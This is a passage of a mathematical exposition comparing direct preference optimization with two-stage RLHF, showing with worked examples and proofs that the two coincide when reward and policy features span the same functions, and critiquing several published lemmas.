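# When direct preference optimization is reward maximum likelihood in other parameters: linear rewards and log-linear policies

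## Two routes from pairwise comparisons to a policy

Preference learning fits a model to people's choices. With language models, a model usually writes two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and developers use many thousands of such picks to adjust the model. They collect choices because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. In their running example, from the public human feedback dataset PRISM, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. The methods described here need only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, with no score for either answer.

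Two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (two-stage RLHF) is the older way to improve a model with such records. Developers first fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a number, and then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed fitting the language model to the choices in one step, without a separate reward model. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), spread quickly because it takes little compute and is simple to run. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

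The argument for direct preference optimization is that both routes lead to the same policy. This is true under certain conditions, which can be stated exactly when the reward is linear and the policy is log-linear.

A policy π, such as a language model, gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The reference policy μ is the model before preference training, usually already tuned on example answers written by people. Prompts come from a distribution ρ, and the set of possible answers is finite, though enormous for text.

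### From choices to a reward

Both routes start from a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

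This is a strong assumption. Under it, the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, then A beats C nine times in ten. Real judges may not behave this way, and a group of judges with different tastes can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that two-stage RLHF and DPO both depend on the assumption, so it does not favour one route over the other.

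The formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted choice, because the 10 cancels in the subtraction. The same is true of adding any amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x. Judges never compare answers to different prompts, so the data don't determine the reward level for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by such an f(x). Comparisons can at most identify the equivalence class.

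To estimate a reward one needs a family of candidates. A linear reward describes each prompt and answer by a list of numbers, the reward features φ(x,y), and weighs them with a reward parameter ω:

r(x,y) = ω · φ(x,y).

In a language model, the features are typically the network's final hidden state, the vector it has computed by the end of the answer. That vector has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues, and ω is the weight vector of a single linear layer placed on top. The linear theory assumes fixed features, but in practice developers tend to train the whole network along with this layer, which changes the features.

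Suppose the data contain n comparisons, and write yᵢʷ for the winner and yᵢˡ for the loser of the i-th. Maximum likelihood picks the ω under which the recorded choices were most probable, which amounts to minimising

L(ω) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( ω · [φ(xᵢ,yᵢʷ) − φ(xᵢ,yᵢˡ)] ).

This is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept. The explanatory variables are feature differences, winner minus loser, and the outcome in every row is a win. The loss is convex in ω, so it has no poor local minima.

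The same expression shows which parts of ω the data leave undetermined. If a feature records the length of the prompt, the winner and loser have the same value, so the difference is zero and the feature's weight can be anything. More generally, Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the directions of ω that affect reward differences. Analysts either impose a normalisation, such as an average reward of zero, or interpret only differences in the fitted reward.

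Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this estimator converges when the true reward is linear and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also showed that a policy trained against the fitted reward can still perform poorly, even when the reward fits the choices well, and that a pessimistic version of the estimate does better when the comparisons cover enough of the relevant answers.

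### From a reward to a policy

With a reward in hand, the obvious policy would always give the highest-scoring answer. Developers avoid it because the fitted reward is reliable only for answers like those that people compared, and a policy free to go anywhere will find answers that the reward model overrates. So they charge for distance from the reference policy, and they measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt it is

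KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y|x) log[ π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ],

with the sum over all answers. It is zero when the two policies agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if π gives some probability to an answer that μ rules out. The regularised value of a policy is its expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts. The number β > 0 is the temperature: the larger it is, the dearer it becomes to leave μ.

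Which policy has the highest regularised value? The question has an exact answer. Fix one prompt, drop it from the notation, and define

πᵣ(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ μ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log[ πᵣ(y)/μ(y) ] + β log Z.

Put this into the regularised value of an arbitrary policy π. The terms in μ cancel, and what remains is

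Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖μ) = β log Z − β KL(π‖πᵣ).

The first term on the right does not involve π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals πᵣ. So πᵣ is the unique best policy, and its regularised value is β log Z. The argument applies to each prompt separately, provided the policy's distribution over responses can be chosen freely at each one.

Under πᵣ, the odds of one answer against another are the reference odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. As β shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the best answer, while a large β leaves the policy close to μ. An answer that μ never gives keeps probability zero however high its reward. The comparisons cannot determine an amount f(x) added to every reward, but the optimal policy does not depend on it, because it multiplies the numerator and Z in the closed form by the same factor.

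Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a language model. Developers instead approximate πᵣ by reinforcement learning. They sample answers from the current model, score them with the reward model, adjust the language model's parameters and repeat. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, list the drawbacks of this stage, including repeated text generation and settings that need delicate tuning.

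### From choices straight to a policy

DPO comes from reading the closed form backwards. The rearranged equation, with the prompt restored, is

r(x,y) = β log[ πᵣ(y|x)/μ(y|x) ] + β log Z(x),

and it expresses a reward through the policy that is optimal for it. The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Comparisons are blind to exactly that kind of term, so it vanishes when one substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula:

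P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log[πᵣ(y₁|x)/μ(y₁|x)] − β log[πᵣ(y₂|x)/μ(y₂|x)] ).

The chance of a choice now depends on the optimal policy and the reference policy and on nothing else. Rafailov and colleagues then put a trainable policy π in the place of πᵣ and fit it by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is

L(π) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( β log[π(yᵢʷ|xᵢ)/μ(yᵢʷ|xᵢ)] − β log[π(yᵢˡ|xᵢ)/μ(yᵢˡ|xᵢ)] ).

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with β log[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] in place of the reward. This quantity is the implicit reward of the policy π. Evaluating it requires only the probabilities that π and μ assign to an answer already in the data, so DPO needs no sampling and never computes Z. Two-stage RLHF uses the temperature β only after fitting the reward model to the choices, whereas DPO includes it in the likelihood.

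Rafailov and colleagues prove that substituting the implicit form for the reward loses no generality, as long as μ gives every answer some probability. Each equivalence class of rewards contains exactly one member that has the implicit form for some policy, namely the one for which Σ μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) equals 1 at every prompt. A policy can therefore explain any pattern of choices that a reward can explain.

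### A hundred comparisons by both routes

The smallest example has one prompt and two answers, A and B. Judges compare them 100 times and prefer A 75 times. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and β is 0.5.

Two-stage RLHF first fits g, the reward of A minus the reward of B, by maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood of the data is 75 log σ(g) + 25 log σ(−g). Its derivative, 75 − 100 σ(g), is zero when σ(g) = 0.75, so g = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. The second stage computes the policy from g. The reference odds of A against B are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the closed form multiplies them by exp(g/β) = exp(2 ln 3) = 9. The new odds are 2.25, so A gets probability 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.692.

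For DPO, let p be the probability that the trained policy gives to A. The implicit reward gap is β log[p/0.2] − β log[(1−p)/0.8], which simplifies to 0.5 log[4p/(1−p)]. The likelihood is the same function as before with this expression in place of g, so it is again largest where the gap equals ln 3. Then 4p/(1−p) = 9, so the odds p/(1−p) are 2.25 and p ≈ 0.692.

The two routes can give different rewards but the same policy. If the reward model scores B at 0, it scores A at 1.099. DPO's implicit rewards are 0.621 for A and −0.478 for B. Each is lower than the reward model's score by β log Z = 0.478, where Z = 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

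With the reward model's scores, the optimal policy answers A with probability 0.692 and has a regularised value of 0.478, which equals β log Z, as the derivation requires. Always answering A gives only 0.294, because the penalty for distance from the reference policy cancels most of the 1.099 reward. The reference policy itself has a value of 0.220.

Because the data fix the gap at ln 3 whatever the temperature, β alone decides how far the policy moves:

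| Temperature β | Factor applied to the reference odds | Probability of A (both routes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.302 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.429 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.692 |
| 0.25 | 81 | 0.953 |

At β = 1 the policy still gives B more often than A, even though three in four judges preferred A. Neither method has failed, because the reference policy gave B four times as often as A, and a penalty of this weight lets the preference data raise the odds of A only by a factor of three.

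### The assumption about the policy

In this example a policy is a single number, p, and either method can set it anywhere between 0 and 1. The general derivation also needs an unrestricted policy, because it sets π equal to πᵣ at every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues state in their appendix that they optimise over "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning all distributions. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states the same condition, that the policy must be flexible enough to be treated as an arbitrary function. Calandriello and colleagues also optimise over all distributions over answers when they call DPO mathematically equivalent to two-stage RLHF.

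Gopalan and colleagues contrast the tabular policy class, which has a separate parameter for every pair of prompt and answer, with real language models, which have far fewer parameters than such pairs. Changing a language model's parameters to make one answer more likely therefore also changes the probabilities of many others.

The simplest restricted class that still resembles a language model is the log-linear one. It describes each prompt and answer by policy features ψ(x,y), weighs them with a policy parameter θ, and sets

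π(y|x) = exp(θ · ψ(x,y)) / Σ exp(θ · ψ(x,y′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all answers y′. The log-odds of two answers are then θ · [ψ(x,y₁) − ψ(x,y₂)], linear in the parameter just as reward gaps are linear in ω. When the reference policy belongs to the class, θ₀ denotes its parameter.

With two answers, one feature is enough to represent every probability of A strictly between 0 and 1. Let ψ be 1 for A and 0 for B, so that θ is the log-odds of A. The hundred comparisons then move the policy from θ₀ = −1.386 to θ = 0.811. If we add a third answer but keep one feature, the policies in the class form a curve inside a two-dimensional set of distributions, and the optimal policy πᵣ will usually lie off that curve. Both methods can still run, but each can only return a policy on the curve, and the original derivation doesn't guarantee that they return the same one.

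*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods using linear rewards and log-linear policies. It allows the reward features φ and the policy features ψ to differ in content and in number. To derive its error bounds, it also assumes that the feature vectors have norm at most 1, that the two parameters are bounded, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The setting is simple enough to work out by hand, and the relation between φ and ψ determines whether the two routes lead to the same policy.

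## Why the two losses are the same function when the features match

In the simplest case, the reward features φ equal the policy features ψ. Suppose also that the reference policy is log-linear with parameter θ₀. Then the DPO loss is the reward model's loss written in another parameter. This follows from a few lines of algebra and holds for any set of comparisons, including ones that no linear reward fits well.

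### The normalising constants cancel

Write φ for the shared features, and A(θ,x) for the logarithm of the sum that normalises a log-linear policy:

A(θ,x) = log Σ exp(θ · φ(x,y′)), with the sum over all answers y′.

The trained policy and the reference policy then have log-probabilities

log π_θ(y|x) = θ · φ(x,y) − A(θ,x),

log μ(y|x) = θ₀ · φ(x,y) − A(θ₀,x).

Subtracting the second line from the first and multiplying by β gives the implicit reward:

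β log[ π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x) ] = β(θ − θ₀) · φ(x,y) − β[ A(θ,x) − A(θ₀,x) ].

The first term on the right is a linear reward with parameter β(θ − θ₀). The second depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels between winner and loser, as β log Z(x) did in the general derivation. What remains inside the logistic function is

β(θ − θ₀) · [ φ(x,yʷ) − φ(x,yˡ) ],

which is the reward gap in the reward model's loss at ω = β(θ − θ₀). Write L_RM for the reward model's loss and L_DPO for the DPO loss of π_θ. Then, for every θ and every dataset,

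L_DPO(θ) = L_RM( β(θ − θ₀) ).

DPO for log-linear policies is therefore a logistic regression, with β times the feature differences as explanatory variables and a known offset that comes from the reference policy. Nika and colleagues also write it this way, but their printed formula omits the factor β from the offset, which matters unless β is 1. They count the offset as one extra dimension. When the reference policy is in the same log-linear class, the offset is a linear combination of the feature differences, so the extra dimension is not needed.

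The two losses therefore have matching minimisers. Let ω̂ minimise L_RM and set θ̂ = θ₀ + ω̂/β. The DPO loss at θ̂ equals L_RM(ω̂). No other θ can have a lower DPO loss, because β(θ − θ₀) would then have a lower reward loss than ω̂. Statisticians call this the invariance of maximum likelihood. For example, someone who sees 75 heads in 100 tosses can estimate the probability of heads as 0.75 or the odds as 3 to 1, and each estimate determines the other, as ω̂ and θ̂ do here.

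### The second stage returns the same parameter

DPO stops at θ̂, but two-stage RLHF has so far produced only the reward ω̂ · φ(x,y) and still has to find a policy. With a log-linear reference policy and the fitted linear reward, the closed form for the optimal policy becomes

πᵣ(y|x) ∝ exp(θ₀ · φ(x,y)) × exp(ω̂ · φ(x,y)/β) = exp( (θ₀ + ω̂/β) · φ(x,y) ).

This is a log-linear policy with parameter θ₀ + ω̂/β, which equals θ̂. Since the best policy overall is log-linear, it is also the best log-linear policy. Nika and colleagues prove a similar lemma for the true reward, under the weaker condition that the policy features can express everything the reward features can.

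Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, state the result for policies proportional to μ(y|x) exp(θ · ψ(y)). This class contains the reference policy μ, whatever its shape, at θ₀ = 0. They note that the reward model and the policy then share one optimal parameter.

The argument rests on six premises:

| Premise | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
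| The reward and the policy have the same features | The implicit reward gap is linear in the reward model's own feature differences, and the optimal policy is log-linear |
| The reference policy belongs to the policy class | log μ becomes θ₀ · φ plus a term in the prompt, in the loss and in the closed form |
| The chance of a choice depends only on the reward gap between two answers to one prompt | The terms A(θ,x) and A(θ₀,x) cancel |
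| DPO and the second stage of RLHF use the same β | Both routes convert ω̂ into θ₀ + ω̂/β |
| ω and θ can take any value | Every θ has its ω and every ω its θ, so the minimisers correspond |
| Developers solve every optimisation problem exactly | Equal loss functions lead to equal policies |

The equivalence also holds when the features differ but span the same functions. It does not require the Bradley–Terry model, because any other function of the reward gap can replace the logistic function. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses this to develop a method for training reward models on ordinal feedback (judgements on an ordered scale), and extends the method to DPO by replacing the explicit reward with the implicit one.

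The results in the table hold even if the true reward is not linear, real choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, or there are few comparisons. These conditions do affect how good the shared policy is.

### Three answers and one feature

The earlier example had only two answers, too few for a log-linear class to restrict the policy. This one has one prompt with three answers, A, B and C, and a single feature with values 2, 1 and 0. Judges compare each pair 100 times. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 80 times, and A beats C 70 times.

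A linear reward with one feature puts A as far above B as B is above C. Both gaps equal ω, and the gap between A and C equals 2ω. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

[60 − 100σ(ω)] + [80 − 100σ(ω)] + 2[70 − 100σ(2ω)] = 0,

which simplifies to σ(ω) + σ(2ω) = 1.4. The solution is ω̂ ≈ 0.576. It fits the choices only roughly:

| Pair | Fitted reward gap | Fitted share of wins | Observed share of wins |
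|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.576 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 0.576 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| A over C | 1.152 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

With a uniform reference policy (so θ₀ = 0) and β = 1, the second stage of RLHF gives the three answers weights of exp(1.152) = 3.16, exp(0.576) = 1.78 and 1. These normalise to the policy (0.53, 0.30, 0.17).

For DPO, the implicit reward gaps of a policy with parameter θ are θ, θ and 2θ, so minimizing the DPO loss means solving the equation above with θ in place of ω, which gives the same three probabilities. The resulting policy's implicit rewards, the logarithms of three times each probability, are 0.468, −0.108 and −0.683. Up to rounding, they are spaced 0.576 apart, as are the rewards 1.152, 0.576 and 0. The two losses are also equal away from the minimum. For example, at θ = ω = 1 both are 0.651, compared with 0.619 at the minimum.

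The single feature restricts the model here. If each answer had its own free reward, maximum likelihood would put A about 0.146 above B and B about 1.027 above C, and the policy would be (0.46, 0.40, 0.14). Both routes miss this policy in the same way, because the feature makes the odds of A against B equal the odds of B against C. Even free rewards could not reproduce the observed shares. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B at odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C at 4 to 1, A should beat C about 86 times in 100, but A won only 70.

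The same data show what the premise about the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). No log-linear policy with this feature has those probabilities, since the odds of A against B are 1 to 3 and the odds of B against C are 3 to 1. If the trained policy must still have the form exp(θ · ψ), normalised, the two routes separate:

| Policy class, with reference policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and β = 1 | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
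|---|---|---|
| exp(θ · ψ), normalised | (0.48, 0.31, 0.21) | (0.55, 0.29, 0.15) |
| μ exp(θ · ψ), normalised | (0.33, 0.56, 0.11) | (0.33, 0.56, 0.11) |

In the first row, DPO's policy class cannot express the peak at B, so θ shifts to compensate, which changes the implied reward. Two-stage RLHF fits ω̂ = 0.576 as before, then selects the nearest policy in its class, measured by KL divergence. The second row uses the class of Shi and colleagues, which contains the reference policy by construction, and the two methods agree again. Developers who start DPO from the reference model and train the whole network also avoid this problem, because the starting weights reproduce the reference policy exactly.

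### One fit serves every temperature

L_RM does not depend on β, so neither does its minimiser ω̂. The reward gaps that DPO implies at its minimum are therefore ω̂ · [φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂)] at every temperature. A larger β only makes θ − θ₀ proportionally smaller.

If a developer trains DPO at five values of the temperature β and compares how well the resulting policies predict held-out choices, the five scores will be equal under the six premises. Held-out choices therefore can't be used to choose β. The developer has to look at the answers the policies produce, or decide in advance how far the model may move from the reference policy.

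Nor does the developer need five training runs. If θ is the parameter trained at temperature β, the parameter for another temperature β′ is

θ′ = θ₀ + (β/β′)(θ − θ₀).

In terms of probabilities, the new policy is proportional to μ(y|x)^(1−β/β′) × π_θ(y|x)^(β/β′). Halving the temperature in the three-answer example means squaring the trained probabilities, dividing by the reference probabilities and normalising, which turns (0.53, 0.30, 0.17) into (0.71, 0.22, 0.07). With the uniform reference policy:

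| Temperature β | θ = 0.576/β | Policy (A, B, C), both routes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | (0.43, 0.32, 0.24) |
| 1 | 0.576 | (0.53, 0.30, 0.17) |
| 0.5 | 1.152 | (0.71, 0.22, 0.07) |
| 0.25 | 2.304 | (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) |

Every row comes from the same 300 comparisons and the same fitted reward.

A second consequence concerns prompts without labels. The second stage of RLHF needs no comparisons of its own. Developers can collect unlabelled prompts cheaply, and it seems natural that more of them should give a better policy. To see why they do not, apply the decomposition of the regularised value at each prompt and average. A policy π_θ falls short of the best value, under the fitted reward, by

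β Σ ρ(x) KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_θ̂(·|x) ),

with the sum over prompts. Every term is zero at θ̂. Changing ρ, or adding prompts to it, changes the weights on terms that all vanish at the same parameter, so the second stage returns θ̂ regardless. More comparisons would of course change ω̂, and θ̂ with it.

This no longer holds when the policy class cannot match the optimal policy at every prompt. The terms then cannot all be zero at once, and which ones the policy makes small depends on the prompt distribution.

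### Matched classes that are not linear

The argument uses linearity only to guarantee that the rewards and the policies describe the same set of reward gaps. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for any class with that property. The paper starts with a class of policies Π and treats the functions log π(y|x), for every π in Π, as a class of rewards. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each of these rewards is a sum over the answer's tokens. The theorem assumes that the reward model searches exactly this class.

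When there is no reference policy, β = 1, and the entropy of the policy replaces the KL penalty, both routes minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. The fitted reward is therefore r̂ = log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that maximises the likelihood directly. The optimal policy for r̂ is proportional to exp(r̂) = π̂, which already sums to one, so it equals π̂. The second stage selects the member of Π with the smallest KL divergence from that optimal policy, which is π̂ because π̂ belongs to Π.

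They prove a second theorem for DPO with a reference policy, which also assumes that the policies minimising the two losses over all distributions lie in Π. One line of the proof needs a small repair. It sets the log-probability of the DPO policy equal to the sum of the log-probabilities under π̂ and μ, but the product of two distributions rarely sums to one, so the equation holds only up to a constant for each prompt. The theorem still holds, because neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy depends on that constant.

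The assumption that these minimisers lie in Π is stronger than necessary. Shi and colleagues drop it and compare the reward class with the class of implicit rewards β log[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] for π in Π, up to terms that depend only on the prompt. If the two classes coincide, the fitted reward is the implicit reward of some π̂ in Π, and π̂ is the optimal policy for it. They conclude that two-stage RLHF and DPO achieve the same regularised value even when the true reward and the optimal policy both lie outside their classes. The three-answer example is a case of this, because its feature is too crude to explain the choices.

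Results with real language models are less tidy. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. To match the two model classes as closely as they could, they built each reward model from the same checkpoint and comparisons as the DPO policy, replacing the output layer with a single linear layer. They then drew 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as judge, this procedure had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than plain DPO across different amounts of training data.

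If the two classes had matched exactly and both losses had been optimised exactly, this difference would not have appeared. At least one of these conditions must have failed, and there is direct evidence that the classes as trained were not the same. On held-out comparisons, reward models that read the whole answer and output one number predicted the choices better than reward models made from summed token log-probabilities. Two networks with the same architecture and starting point can still be trained over different sets of functions.

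The evidence agrees better with the prediction about unlabelled prompts. Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the dataset of example summaries, nearly tripling the data for the second stage, and the win rate barely changed. They ran the experiment for a different reason, to test whether redundant samples make it easier to find a good policy. The result fits the theory of matched classes but is weak support for it, since a policy can also stop improving because it has little more to learn from its reward model.

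### Refitting as new choices arrive

The argument so far covers a fixed set of comparisons. In the online setting, the current policy generates new answers, people compare them, and developers refit the model on everything collected so far. The two routes might then produce increasingly different policies, because a small difference between their policies in one round would lead to different answers, and so different data, in the next.

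*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that they do not drift if each round is solved exactly. The procedure starts from the reference policy. In each round, a prompt arrives, the current policy generates two answers independently, and a person chooses one. The reward model is the maximum-likelihood fit to all comparisons so far, and the next policy is optimal for that reward. The penalty is always measured from the original reference policy, not the previous round's policy.

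Kang defines the DPO policy class as the set of optimal policies for the rewards in the reward class, so the two classes match by construction. On any history of comparisons, the DPO loss of a policy in this class then equals the loss of the reward that produced it. Online DPO and reward fitting both start at the reference policy. If they have the same policy in one round and see the same answers and choices, they have the same minimisers in the next. By induction, they have the same policy in every round, provided they pick the same reward when several fit equally well. Kang can therefore apply a guarantee proved for reward fitting to online DPO.

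Kang makes the claim only for exact optimisation over matched classes, not for approximate implementations. The accompanying simulation uses the same linear and log-linear setting as this section. Its prompts and answers are described by five numbers each, there are six possible answers, and the reward is linear in the 25 products of those numbers. The curves for online DPO and online RLHF necessarily coincide because, as Kang states in an appendix, they come from the same trajectories.

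Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can reach a higher regularised value than two-stage RLHF when the matched reward and policy classes contain neither the true reward nor the optimal policy. This is compatible with Kang's result because Kang gives both methods the same data in every round, whereas Shi and colleagues fit the reward model to pairs drawn from the reference policy and let online DPO draw its own. When no member of the class fits all the choices, the best fit depends on which pairs people compare. With the three answers above, comparing only A with B would give ω̂ = 0.405, and comparing only B with C would give 1.386. Two-stage RLHF would benefit in the same way if its reward model were refitted to the pairs online DPO draws.

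## What counts as the same features

The proof above used one list of features, φ, for both the reward and the policy. If the reward and the policy use different lists, both routes lead to the same policy when the two lists can produce the same set of functions. Lists that differ in length, order or scale can meet this condition, and lists that look much alike can fail it.

Let the span of φ be the set of all functions ω · φ(x,y), one for each value of ω, and define the span of ψ in the same way. Suppose for now that the reference policy belongs to the log-linear class. Then φ and ψ are matched features if their spans contain the same functions up to terms that depend on the prompt alone. In symbols, every ω must have a θ, and every θ an ω, for which

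ω · φ(x,y) = θ · ψ(x,y) + f(x) for all prompts x and answers y.

The function f may change with ω. It drops out when one subtracts two answers to the same prompt:

ω · [φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂)] = θ · [ψ(x,y₁) − ψ(x,y₂)].

Under this condition, reward modeling and DPO maximize likelihood over the same set of reward gaps, so the proof for identical features still applies. If ω̂ is the fitted reward parameter, both methods return the log-linear policy with a parameter θ̂ for which β(θ̂ − θ₀) · ψ(x,y) has the same gaps as ω̂ · φ(x,y).

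One can check the condition by subtracting from each feature its average over the answers to the same prompt, which removes any term that depends only on the prompt. With one prompt and three answers, the reward feature (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, −1). The policy feature (5, 3, 1) becomes (2, 0, −2), which is a multiple of the centred reward feature, so the two match. The policy feature (4, 1, 0) becomes (2.33, −0.67, −1.67), which is not a multiple, so it doesn't match, even though it ranks the answers in the same order. With several features, the centred reward features form the rows of one matrix and the centred policy features the rows of another, with a column for each prompt and answer. The features match if these two matrices and the matrix formed by stacking them all have the same rank.

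The condition must hold for all prompts together, because they share one parameter. Suppose two prompts each have answers A and B, and the reward feature is 1 for A and 0 for B at both. The policy feature is the same at the first prompt, but at the second it is −1 for A and 0 for B. At either prompt alone, the features match. If judges prefer A 75% of the time at each prompt, the fitted reward parameter is ω̂ = ln 3. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy gives A probability 0.75 at both prompts, which no single θ can do. The comparisons at the two prompts push θ equally in opposite directions, so DPO stops at θ = 0 and gives A probability 0.5 at both.

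### Why prompt-only terms must be allowed

For identical features, the condition holds with f = 0. Prompt-only terms are unavoidable when comparing rewards with the log-probabilities of policies, because log-probabilities contain a normalising constant for each prompt. Swamy and colleagues state their theorem for a reward class that equals the class of log-probabilities, regardless of how each is parametrised. A linear reward class never satisfies this exactly, because it contains the reward that is zero for every answer, and the log-probabilities of two or more answers can't all be zero. For example, the uniform policy over three answers gives each a log-probability of −1.10, which differs from the zero reward by a constant. If we ignore prompt-only terms, the theorem covers linear rewards and log-linear policies with the same features.

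Gopalan and colleagues call a true reward realisable if it equals the implicit reward of some policy in the class. Here too, "equals" has to mean equal up to an added constant. They give three answers the rewards (2, 3, 1) and then work with (1, 2, 0), since both predict the same choices. Subtracting the mean from either one gives (0, 1, −1).

A prompt-only term can still mislead anyone who compares rewards across prompts. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through a machine with low or high mileage, which acts as the prompt, and an owner who can keep or replace it. Keeping it is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it is worth −0.5 at either. Rawat computes the optimal policy at a temperature of 0.5 and then recovers the rewards from it:

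| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Reward recovered from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.000 | 0.239 |
| Low | Replace | −0.500 | −1.261 |
| High | Keep | 0.200 | 0.301 |
| High | Replace | −0.500 | −0.399 |

The gap between keeping and replacing is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage in both columns. But the original reward for keeping is higher at low mileage, while the recovered one is higher at high mileage. The implicit reward of a DPO policy can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but not answers to different prompts.

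### Equality and one-way inclusion

Suppose the policy features can express every reward gap that the reward features can, and some others too. The optimal policy for any linear reward is then log-linear, so the second stage of RLHF can reach it exactly. RLHF and DPO may still produce different policies, because the reward model lacks the extra parameters that DPO fits to the preference data.

In the three-answer data from the previous section, A beat B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beat C in 80 of 100 and A beat C in 70 of 100. Suppose the reward has the single feature (2, 1, 0), and the policy has two features, one marking A and one marking B, which are enough to represent every positive distribution over three answers. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, two-stage RLHF still returns (0.53, 0.30, 0.17), but DPO can now set the gaps between A and B and between B and C independently,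 and it returns (0.46, 0.40, 0.14).

If the true reward is linear in φ, the extra parameter only fits chance variation in the choices, and DPO and two-stage RLHF converge as the number of comparisons grows. If the observed counts had been 64, 64 and 76, the two methods would have returned almost the same policy even with the extra feature. If the true reward isn't linear in φ, the extra parameter lets DPO learn something that the reward model can't.

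The reward features can instead express more than the policy features. Shi and colleagues construct cases like this where the two routes return different policies.

Equal spans are also necessary if the routes are to agree on every dataset, provided the second stage may choose any policy. Suppose some linear reward has gaps that the policy features can't reproduce, and judges compare every pair many times, choosing in nearly the proportions that this reward predicts. The reward model then recovers the reward almost exactly, and the second stage returns a policy close to its optimum. DPO can't return a policy close to that optimum, since every policy in its class has an implicit reward in the span of ψ. If instead the policy features can produce gaps that the reward features can't, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.

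There are degenerate exceptions when the second stage must stay in the log-linear class. For example, if every policy feature is zero, the class contains only the uniform policy, so both routes return it whatever the reward features are.

### The inclusion lemma of Nika and colleagues

Lemma 4.1 in the comparison by Nika and colleagues covers the one-way inclusion. Φ is the matrix with one row for each reward feature and one column for each pair of prompt and answer, and Ψ is the corresponding matrix of policy features. By the lemma, if the true reward is linear, the reference policy is log-linear and the column space of Φ lies inside the column space of Ψ, then some log-linear policy is optimal for the true reward.

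The column spaces are the wrong ones to compare. A column of Φ lists the reward features of one answer, and a column of Ψ lists its policy features, so their lengths can differ. If the lengths are equal and the features in each list are linearly independent, both column spaces contain every vector of that length, so the printed condition holds even if the reward and policy features are unrelated.

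The condition can hold while the conclusion fails. Suppose there is one prompt with three answers, A, B and C, a uniform reference policy, and β = 1. The reward feature is (1, ½, 0) with weight 1, and the policy feature is (0, 1, 0). Both column spaces are the whole real line. The optimal policy makes A more likely than C by a factor of e ≈ 2.72, but every policy in the class gives A and C equal probability.

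The appendix proof uses the right condition without naming it. Its last step solves

Ψᵀ(θ* − θ₀) = Φᵀω*

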